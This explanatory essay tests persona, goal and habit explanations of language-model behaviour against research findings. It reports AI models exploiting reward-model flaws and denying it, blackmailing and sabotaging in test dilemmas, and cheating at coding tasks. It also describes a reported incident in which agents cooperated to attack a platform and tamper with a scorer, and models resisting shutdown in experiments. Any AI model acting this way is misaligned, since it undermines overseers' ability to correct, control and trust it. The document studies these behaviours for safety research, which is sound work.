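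Activity inside the network also provides some evidence. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-4o by Wang and others, who found a pattern of activity that was stronger in the misaligned versions. Amplifying this pattern made the model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. We would expect this if fine-tuning had moved the Assistant towards characters the network had already learned.

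Some results are harder to predict with the rule than others. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began answering other questions as if it lived in the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Someone using the rule might well have predicted that. The rule is less helpful with a result from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025). In *Inoculation Prompting*, they produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, but not by training it on popular tastes. One can say afterwards that the unusual answers sounded like a troll's, but most people would probably have predicted a harmless eccentric.

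A fairer test of the rule would be to show the training examples to people who don't know the outcome, ask them to describe who might have written the answers, and base the predictions on those descriptions.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the answers

If training examples teach the model about a character, changing the prompt should change what it learns, even when the answers stay the same. Developers use this effect in inoculation prompting. They add an instruction requesting or describing the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then remove it when they use the model.

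In an example from Anthropic's summary, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, these wider effects disappeared. The summary compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1. They first trained it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating and unusual tastes. This greatly reduced the misalignment in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such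 as writing insecure code.

The content of the instruction matters. A description of a coding assistant whose code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical description without the error did not, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols.

Tan and colleagues suggest a different explanation that doesn't involve characters. Training changes a network more when the network gives the right output a low probability, because the loss is then larger. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes the Spanish answers probable, so training on them does little to make the model speak Spanish without the instruction.

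Both explanations fit most of the results. The surprise explanation better accounts for the result with the "malicious, evil" instruction, which makes insecure code more likely without making it more innocent. A defender of the persona model could reply that the Assistant is only playing a part, like the child in the school play. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that instructions protect better when they bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training, as the surprise explanation predicts.

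Researchers could test between the two explanations with an instruction that excuses the behaviour without making it more likely. For example, the prompt could say that the code will never run, so any security holes are harmless. They would first check that the untrained model writes no more insecure code with this prompt than without it. The persona model predicts that the excuse would still protect against broad misalignment, while the surprise explanation predicts little or no protection.

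A further experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that the two explanations may partly describe the same process. They first trained a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers that were both in Spanish and in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the prompts in this second stage limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Bob" made the Spanish less surprising because the model had already learned that Bob answers in Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and it is unclear why.

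Inoculation also has limits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out harmful behaviour often failed, possibly because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". Tan and colleagues could restore broad misalignment in inoculated models with a system prompt that mentioned only the security of the model's code. If training had taught the models only to follow instructions, such a prompt should not have made them hostile. They may instead have learned to be hostile only in certain contexts, much as the model of Barzdukas and colleagues learned to refuse questions with a certain label.

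### Flaws that training left out

Another experiment tested whether training can teach a general aim. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model that exploited flaws in a reward model, the network that scores replies in place of human raters, and hid that it was doing so. They then challenged four teams of people to investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download.

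In both versions, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and lower scores to health advice that sends people to a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws, and tried to remove every training example where any of five others could apply. Finally, they trained it to deny what it was doing.

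Both models also exploited the five held-out flaws. A list of trained habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, can't explain this, because training hadn't rewarded any habits that exploit those five.

The goal-based explanation is that the model wants high scores and believes the documents about how to get them. But the model may instead have learned that the Assistant is a character whose replies have the features on that list. It would then include those features whether or not they led to high scores. Descriptions alone can change behaviour in this way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the model was told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this.

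The two explanations predict different behaviour when the model learns of a new flaw in reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, such as for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to somebody else, such as a mathematician. They then asked about an unrelated article. A model that wants high scores should adopt the preference more often when it is attributed to reward models. The Llama version adopted it only slightly more often in that case, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In a version based on a Claude Haiku model, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. So the learned description explains the Llama version at least as well as a goal does, and the case for a goal is stronger for the Haiku version.

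Outcome devaluation would be a more direct test. Researchers could tell one copy of the model that developers have corrected the reward model so that it now penalizes needless chocolate. If that copy understands the change but keeps adding chocolate as often as before, the description explains its behaviour better than a goal of getting high scores.

The training method also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model on pairs of replies, making the high-scoring reply more likely relative to the low-scoring one. When they instead trained it to imitate only the high-scoring replies, it exploited the held-out flaws less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suggest that their filter missed some examples where a held-out flaw applied but the reply didn't exploit it, so imitation taught the model not to exploit those flaws. The low-scoring replies usually exploited no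 flaws, so the pairs still taught the model to exploit flaws in general.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difference between models. After training on some ways of cheating at coding problems, Qwen models cheated significantly more often in ways they hadn't been trained on, but only when the researchers asked them to cheat. GPT-OSS models did so whether or not anyone asked. The Qwen models may just have become better at cheating on request, while the GPT-OSS result suggests a broader tendency to cheat.

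The model's own account does not settle which explanation is right. Before it was trained in concealment, the Llama version told a user that it recommended documentaries because of flaws in reward models. Afterwards, it said that it simply considered them valuable suggestions. Both times, it gave the answer it had most recently been trained to give.

### Refusals, reasons and stories

Developers rely on the same kind of carry-over when they try to train good behaviour, since they cannot train a model on every situation it will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate averaged 22% across the three kinds of dilemma.

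Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. An explanation by trained behaviour would predict a larger improvement, because the examples were so close to the test. With examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

The persona rule suggests why. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone, without giving reasons, could be a decent character, a timid one, or one that never noticed the opportunity. Stated reasons rule out many of these alternatives. A simpler possibility is that the model learned a habit of writing about ethics before it acts, and that this habit affects what it does next. To check, researchers could tell the trained model to act without explaining itself and see whether the improvement remains.

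In the most efficient training data, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This data achieved the same improvement as a set 28 times as large in which the AI itself faced the dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated test of its conduct. A habit of refusing certain actions would not explain this, because the assistant in the advice examples had no such actions to refuse.

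Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, so his assessment doesn't come from hostility to it.

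The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues, too, found that training on dilemmas close to the test carried over poorly. Anthropic used such data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. They chose those kinds after trying many, and tested them mainly on a few sorts of dilemma, so their results do not show that a new attempt would usually succeed.

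OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects of training on stories and similar documents generalized little. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well and another on the same number about AIs choosing badly. The first copy did better on questions close to those documents, but the difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests, and the second copy behaved better on one of them. However, the first copy did better on the blackmail test, which agrees with Anthropic's result.

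The later training may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and trained both copies on mathematics, coding and reasoning. Anthropic followed its documents with some training on how the Assistant should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if developers first train them on different descriptions of their intended character. Documents may therefore matter mostly because they change what the model learns from later examples. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's were about AIs in general and many of Anthropic's were about Claude.

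The persona model allows the Assistant to vary between contexts, so it can still be right when trained behavior carries over poorly to new ones. In the research-sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if some of its training applied only to a character called Claude. But the persona model predicts very little about such cases unless investigators say before a test which changes of name, task or tools they expect to bring out a different character.

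### Whether the network has aims of its own

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They describe a range of views, three of which differ on where the chatbot's aims are located.

| View | Where aims come from | What to expect in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only from the characters that the network simulates | Purposeful behaviour always fits some character |
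| Router | Partly from a simple mechanism that selects the character | Each passage fits a character, but the changes of character serve an end that training rewarded |
| Shoggoth, named after a monster in horror fiction | From the network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | The network may drop the character and pursue something else |

On the router view, a system could serve a goal that none of its characters has. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed to lose interest. Asking what the Assistant wants would not reveal this pattern, because each character could be sincere.

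Marks and colleagues give a similar example about deception. Suppose developers train a knowledgeable chatbot to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a character who knows about them and lies, or it might switch to an honest character whose knowledge stops in 2020. An investigator could ask about the Olympics and a 2022 event in a single question. The honest character would know about neither, while the liar could still describe the 2022 event. A narrow habit of denying knowledge of the Olympics would give the same result as the liar, so the investigator would need other evidence to tell those two apart.

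The evidence counts against the extreme views but does little to decide between the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. We might expect a network with strong goals of its own to show them when this formatting is missing, but the completions typically look like those of a network that has only had pre-training.

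But another experiment shows that post-training affects text outside the Assistant's replies. Researchers wrote a message in which a user promised to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the AI would work out a probability with dice, and if it landed tails, the AI would write a program for poisoning a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the network typically gave the two results about equal probability across 50 versions of the message.

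This result fits the shoggoth view if the network itself prefers the harmless task, and the operating-system view if the Assistant's traits affect how the network writes other characters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the network favoured the outcome the Assistant would also want.

Better evidence would come from an outcome that training rewarded but the Assistant has no reason to want. If a chatbot's developers rewarded engagement but its character is otherwise indifferent to it, long conversations might be such an outcome. Researchers could check whether the network favours events that prolong conversations even when it is writing as the user or as a narrator. They would then test whether it stops favouring those events when long conversations become worthless, and whether it finds new ways to prolong conversations when the usual ones are blocked. If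 it did both across several characters who had no reason to care, that would be good evidence of an aim outside the Assistant.

Such aims may become more likely as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play superhuman chess and Go without any human examples, so any goals they have cannot come from characters they have read about. Marks and colleagues think that a network that has already learned characters can more easily reuse them, but that very large amounts of post-training could weaken this advantage. Their impression was that the persona model had not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Developers could measure this by saving copies of a model throughout a long run of reinforcement learning, using the persona rule to predict how each copy will behave in new situations, and checking whether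 the predictions are worse for later copies.

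## Measuring how consistently language models pursue goals

A goal helps us predict a system's behaviour only if the system still pursues it when the task or its wording changes, and hours into a long run. If an agent checks its work carefully in one task and barely at all in another, we can predict little by saying that it wants to do good work. Researchers have measured this consistency in several ways, and it rises with capability on some measures but not on others.

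### Effort relative to ability

Since failure may only reflect a lack of skill, a measure of goal-directedness has to allow for ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use this score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

To estimate the result at full ability, they test each of the necessary skills separately, then simulate a model that uses all of them.

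In one task, the model must pick two of several blocks to build the tallest tower. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by about 10%. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model measures single blocks well enough to average 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

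Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so. Conversation length doesn't fully explain the drop, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation.

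The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But the score did not closely follow ability. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement of blocks almost perfectly, yet did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

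The score measures only how consistently a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may have learned in training to keep its answers short, which could be a competing goal or just a habit. A high score is ambiguous too, since a model could earn one by following a trained routine of measuring every block five times. Weaker models sometimes repeated a measurement because they were stuck in a loop, which looks like persistence if one only counts measurements.

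### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that pursues the wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers define a model's incoherence as the share of its total error that comes from variance.

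Suppose two coding agents attempt the same task many times, and every program they write fails two of the same ten tests. One agent always fails the same two, while the other fails a random pair each time. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the random agent averages 0.8 on every test, so on each test its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
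|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails two tests at random | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Consistent failure does not show that an agent has a goal, because the agent may have misread one requirement or have a bad habit. An agent with a goal can also fail inconsistently. For example, an agent whose goal is a clean test report might use a different trick each time and break different parts of the program.

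Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions take more reasoning, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning but considerably more incoherent.

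Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4. So longer reasoning may not cause incoherence, and a model may instead reason for longer when its reasoning has gone wrong. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced incoherence, because it divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

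Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but, with some noise, less consistent on the hardest. Some of this drop in consistency may come from the way incoherence is calculated. If the random agent above improved until it failed each test in only 5% of attempts, its incoherence would rise from 80% to 95%, even though it had become more reliable. But the calculation can't explain the whole pattern, because errors and incoherence fell together on easy questions.

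Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their evidence is mainly about ordinary mistakes on tasks with clear right answers, and they did not think the training objectives for these tasks were meaningfully flawed. They worry that where the objective is flawed, the bias it causes would come to dominate as models improve. For example, training rewarded flattery, so we would expect a better-trained model to flatter more consistently.

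### Preferences and wording

If a model has stable preferences, its choices should fit a single ranking. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

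They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

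A model could rank outcomes without doing anything to bring them about, so a ranking alone doesn't show that it has a goal. Two other results are more relevant. In 20 short scenarios, larger models tended to value a situation by the outcomes it was likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This helps predict their choices but leaves many of them unexplained.

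Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, which hides some effects of presentation. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent instead of inconsistent. They report that larger models were more consistent across such variations, but the form of the question can still matter. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, yet the researchers say that it may deny such preferences when asked outright. In the earlier experiment with essays and translations, the preferences that models expressed were not reflected in how well they worked.

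### From reported beliefs to decisions

To predict an action from a goal, we also need to know what the system believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the probabilities a model reports help predict its decisions, and whether its decisions help predict those probabilities. They cite earlier work in which rewording a problem led models to contradictory actions, so they included several wordings of the same decision.

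The models judged whether patients should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way social science experiments had turned out. Each domain had 500 cases, and for each case the researchers asked for three probability judgements and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. Some of the decision prompts described the same stakes in different ways. For example, a bet might gain 2 points if a patient has the disease and lose 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is p, the bet breaks even when 2p = 1 − p, so a model maximising expected points should accept whenever p is above one third. Other prompts gave the one-third threshold directly, or described missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

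Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single degree of belief, z, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. For each decision they fitted

ln( P(yes) / P(no) ) = α + β · ln( z / (1 − z) )

where β sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief and α shifts the threshold. They inferred z from the probability judgements and predicted the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the judgements. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. They did much worse for weaker models.

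For the most capable models, the formula also predicted decisions accurately for wordings and domains that were not used to fit it. For the best models, a single reported probability was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the action as a bet, but the strongest models largely responded the same way to equivalent wordings.

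Beliefs also varied between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and after each round of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the rounds of reasoning. An investigator who wants to explain an action should therefore ask the copy of the model that took it, since a fresh copy may reach a different view.

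These were single decisions, and the prompts often gave the model its goal. A trained rule such as "say yes when the probability exceeds the stated threshold" would produce the same answers as a desire to do what is best for the patient. Still, the results justify using a capable model's reported beliefs to predict its choices.

### How capability affects the choice of explanation

When a capable model faces one clearly described decision, it is reasonable to start from the goal in the prompt and the model's reported beliefs. For a weaker model, an explanation that includes the prompt's wording will often predict more, just as how common a cipher was predicted GPT-4's errors better than the model's aim did. For a long task, the forecast should also allow for errors that serve no goal, even if the model is very capable.

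Greater capability can also make it harder to tell which goal a model has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a capable system with a bad aim may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. Success on a task therefore becomes weaker evidence that the model has the goal its developers intended.

Longer and more varied reinforcement learning might make goal-based explanations more accurate, by favouring general motives over collections of habits. Suppose an agent's habits handle 98% of steps correctly, and one mishandled step ruins the task. The agent will complete about 90% of 5-step tasks but only 36% of 50-step tasks. An agent that can work out what would lead to success when no habit applies will complete more of the long tasks, so training will reinforce whatever makes it work that out. Variety also favours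 general motives, because a cue that predicts reward in one kind of task may not predict it in another. Coding, mathematics and research tasks all have graded results, so the general motive could be one of the fitness-seeking ones.

The reply is that habits are faster to compute than plans and often good enough. Some habits also work in many situations. For example, "read the error message, change something and run it again" will get a coding agent through many unfamiliar problems without the agent needing to represent the final outcome. If habits like this raise the share of situations the agent handles from 98% to 99.9%, it completes about 95% of 50-step tasks, and a general motive could improve that rate only slightly.

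As another reason for doubt, Hägele and colleagues argue that only a vanishingly small share of possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes step by step) optimise one fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect AIs to do so "without considerable effort". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because training does not pick systems at random, and systems that follow any other exact rule are just as rare.

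Their experiment with small networks is better evidence. They trained the networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But they only learned to copy individual correct steps. Reinforcement learning on long tasks also rewards an agent for recovering from its own mistakes, which might reduce the variance.

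Developers could test the argument on copies of a model saved during a long run of reinforcement learning. They could compare how the copies respond when an outcome loses its value and when the usual means of reaching an outcome is blocked. If general motives are replacing habits, later copies should adapt better to both changes.

### Inferring a motive shared by many agents

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that they seemed to want mainly to understand the test's automated scorer, more than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that they wanted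 to understand the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it.

The main evidence is the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The investigators had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
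| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

When the AI models had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two were often hard to separate, because an agent might have wanted the records for a reason other than finding a solution.

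The agents' beliefs provide further evidence. Many were confident that nobody could solve their task in the permitted way, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They had also found out how to produce the expected answer, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI was not running that check, so the answer alone would have passed. A habit of submitting the right answer once it is available would have led the agents to submit it and stop. Wanting to pass, together with the false belief about the check, explains why they remained interested in the scorer.

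The case also suggests that an aim can persist through a long run, since some agents worked for days. However, they could correct one another, which an agent working alone cannot do.

METR's report also contains evidence for several rival explanations. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and METR thinks that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This may explain when the motive appeared without replacing the motive as an explanation. A wish to help other agents is a more serious rival. Agents shared what they learned even when they did not clearly benefit. If each agent cared only about its own result, we might expect it to leave the common work to others, but METR did not notice this.

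Some agents provided something close to a devaluation test. They believed they had already disqualified themselves, which made their own result nearly worthless to them, but they kept helping the others. This is evidence that their own score was not their only motive, though it is weakened because some of them still hoped to restore their chances.

A trained habit of accepting other agents' requests could also explain much of the helping, even if many agents had no interest in the outcome. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and METR notes that they may have taken other agents' assignments as instructions. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, which fits a habit better than a plan.

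The figures in the table may be unreliable. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, for most of their analysis. The 100 agents are also not independent evidence, because nearly all were copies of one internal model and they read each other's messages. A reason that one agent wrote down could have spread to the rest.

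METR could not run that model, and the agreed scope did not include how its behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover both the motives that drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

With access to the model, investigators could run copies in isolation to see whether each becomes interested in the scorer without reading about it from other agents. They could also put agents back in contact and tell one that the scorer accepts any correct answer. If its only goal is to pass, it should submit its answer and stop. If its goal is to help the others, it should tell them first. If it is following assignments, it should keep working on them until another agent cancels them.

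## A worked example: why some models resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that some language models interfered with their shutdown mechanism and kept working. The press wrote of a "survival drive", while other researchers blamed unclear instructions. Several groups have since varied the experiment's conditions, so we can check both explanations against new evidence.

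### What Palisade observed

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut down the machine, which would leave the task unfinished. The model could allow the shutdown or interfere with it.

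When the researchers gave no instruction about shutdown, eight of the thirteen models interfered at least once in 1,000 trials, according to ScienceAlert. Six still did so when told to allow shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed shutdown unless the researchers told them to avoid it.

The wording of the instruction to allow shutdown greatly affected how often the models resisted. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow it. A request in the user prompt to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers added that the request applied even if the task was unfinished, but in only 2% when they also said that it took priority over "literally any other instruction".

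Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, although developers usually intend system prompts to have more authority than users' messages. With the instruction there, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of runs. The instruction's position probably explains this high rate, because even the strictest wording led to resistance in only 2% of runs when it was in the user prompt. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead links the 97% to stricter wording.

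### Three explanations that can fail

One explanation is that the model values its own continued operation, whatever its task, and interferes with shutdown to keep running. If so, it should resist more when it has more to lose from being shut down, all else being equal.

Another explanation is that the model wants to finish the assigned task and expects shutdown to prevent this. Petr Lebedev, a spokesperson for Palisade, compared this to a robot that looks both ways before crossing the road to fetch coffee, because it couldn't bring the coffee if a car hit it. If this explanation is right, the model should stop resisting once it learns that shutdown can't affect the result, or that the result no longer matters.

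The functional explanation is that reinforcement learning gave the models a habit. Models earn reward for completing tasks, often by getting past obstacles, so when they meet an obstacle in the middle of a task, they may try to get past it regardless of how much the result matters. The cues here could be unanswered problems, a way to submit answers, and an obstacle within reach of the model's tools.

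Palisade's account includes both a goal of finishing the task and a habit of getting around obstacles. Its researchers think it most likely that some models learn during reinforcement learning to prioritize completing tasks over carefully following instructions. Lebedev also told ScienceAlert that this training teaches models to get around obstacles, and that a person announcing a shutdown is just another obstacle. A model could learn to get around obstacles whether or not it cares about the result.

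Developers also train models to obey, so a defender of any of the three explanations could blame a failed prediction on obedience. The table therefore lists the predictions before the results.

| Change | Goal of survival | Goal of finishing the task | Habit of completing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction clearly puts shutdown first | Resistance continues | Resistance falls, because stopping is now part of what the user asked for | Resistance falls if the wording triggers trained obedience |
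| The instruction moves from the user prompt to the system prompt | No change | No change, or less resistance | Resistance may rise or fall |
| No task is left | Resistance continues | No resistance | Little or no resistance, because the cues are gone |
| Shutdown threatens the model but not the task | Resistance | No resistance | Little or no resistance |

The habit explanation supports only a weak prediction about the system prompt, because the prediction depends on what kinds of prompts the companies used in training, and outsiders don't know that.

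### When the instruction is clear

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior in a close copy of Palisade's environment. With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the user's message warned that a shutdown might come and told Gemini to comply, the rate rose to 84%. When the message also said that this instruction took precedence over all others, Gemini complied every time.

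The 7% figure makes Gemini look more resistant to shutdown than it was. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even an attempt to save its answers first. Palisade counted only interference with the shutdown. In its early tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered in 9 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, according to Import AI (2025).

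Gemini's written reasoning suggests why the clearer message worked. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to complete its main task, or at least keep its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. One of the investigators compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume the real puzzle was how to take the key anyway. This is a version of the task explanation in which the model is unsure what the task is.

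The clearer message also included an instruction to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by issuing no command at all. So the improvement may come partly from telling the model how to comply.

The same wording ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. An independent replication published by BlueDot tested o4-mini with Palisade's code and measure of resistance. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with wording based on Google DeepMind's. If the wording made no difference, the chance of all 15 cases occurring with Palisade's prompt would be less than 1 in 50,000. The replication confirms the effect in only one model, and it doesn't show which change produced the effect because it changed several parts of the prompt together.

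A result of zero doesn't mean that resistance is impossible. If none of n independent runs shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95% confidence. That is 0.3% for Gemini's 1,000 runs and 3% for the replication's 100.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive, so evidence against one did not contradict them. They added that some models in their tests still resisted when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its environment and agreed that they worked less well than its own. But it did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most persistently, so its results do not show that clear wording would stop every model from resisting.

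### When only the model is at stake

Google DeepMind also tested its original instructions with the shutdown moved to after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. A model that valued its own operation would have had as much reason to resist this later shutdown as the earlier one.

In another version, the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied every time. This is weaker evidence against a preference for survival than it seems, because the team combined the threat with its clearest instruction, which had already produced full compliance. A mild preference could have existed without changing the result. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because a mild preference would have been more likely to lower compliance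 there.

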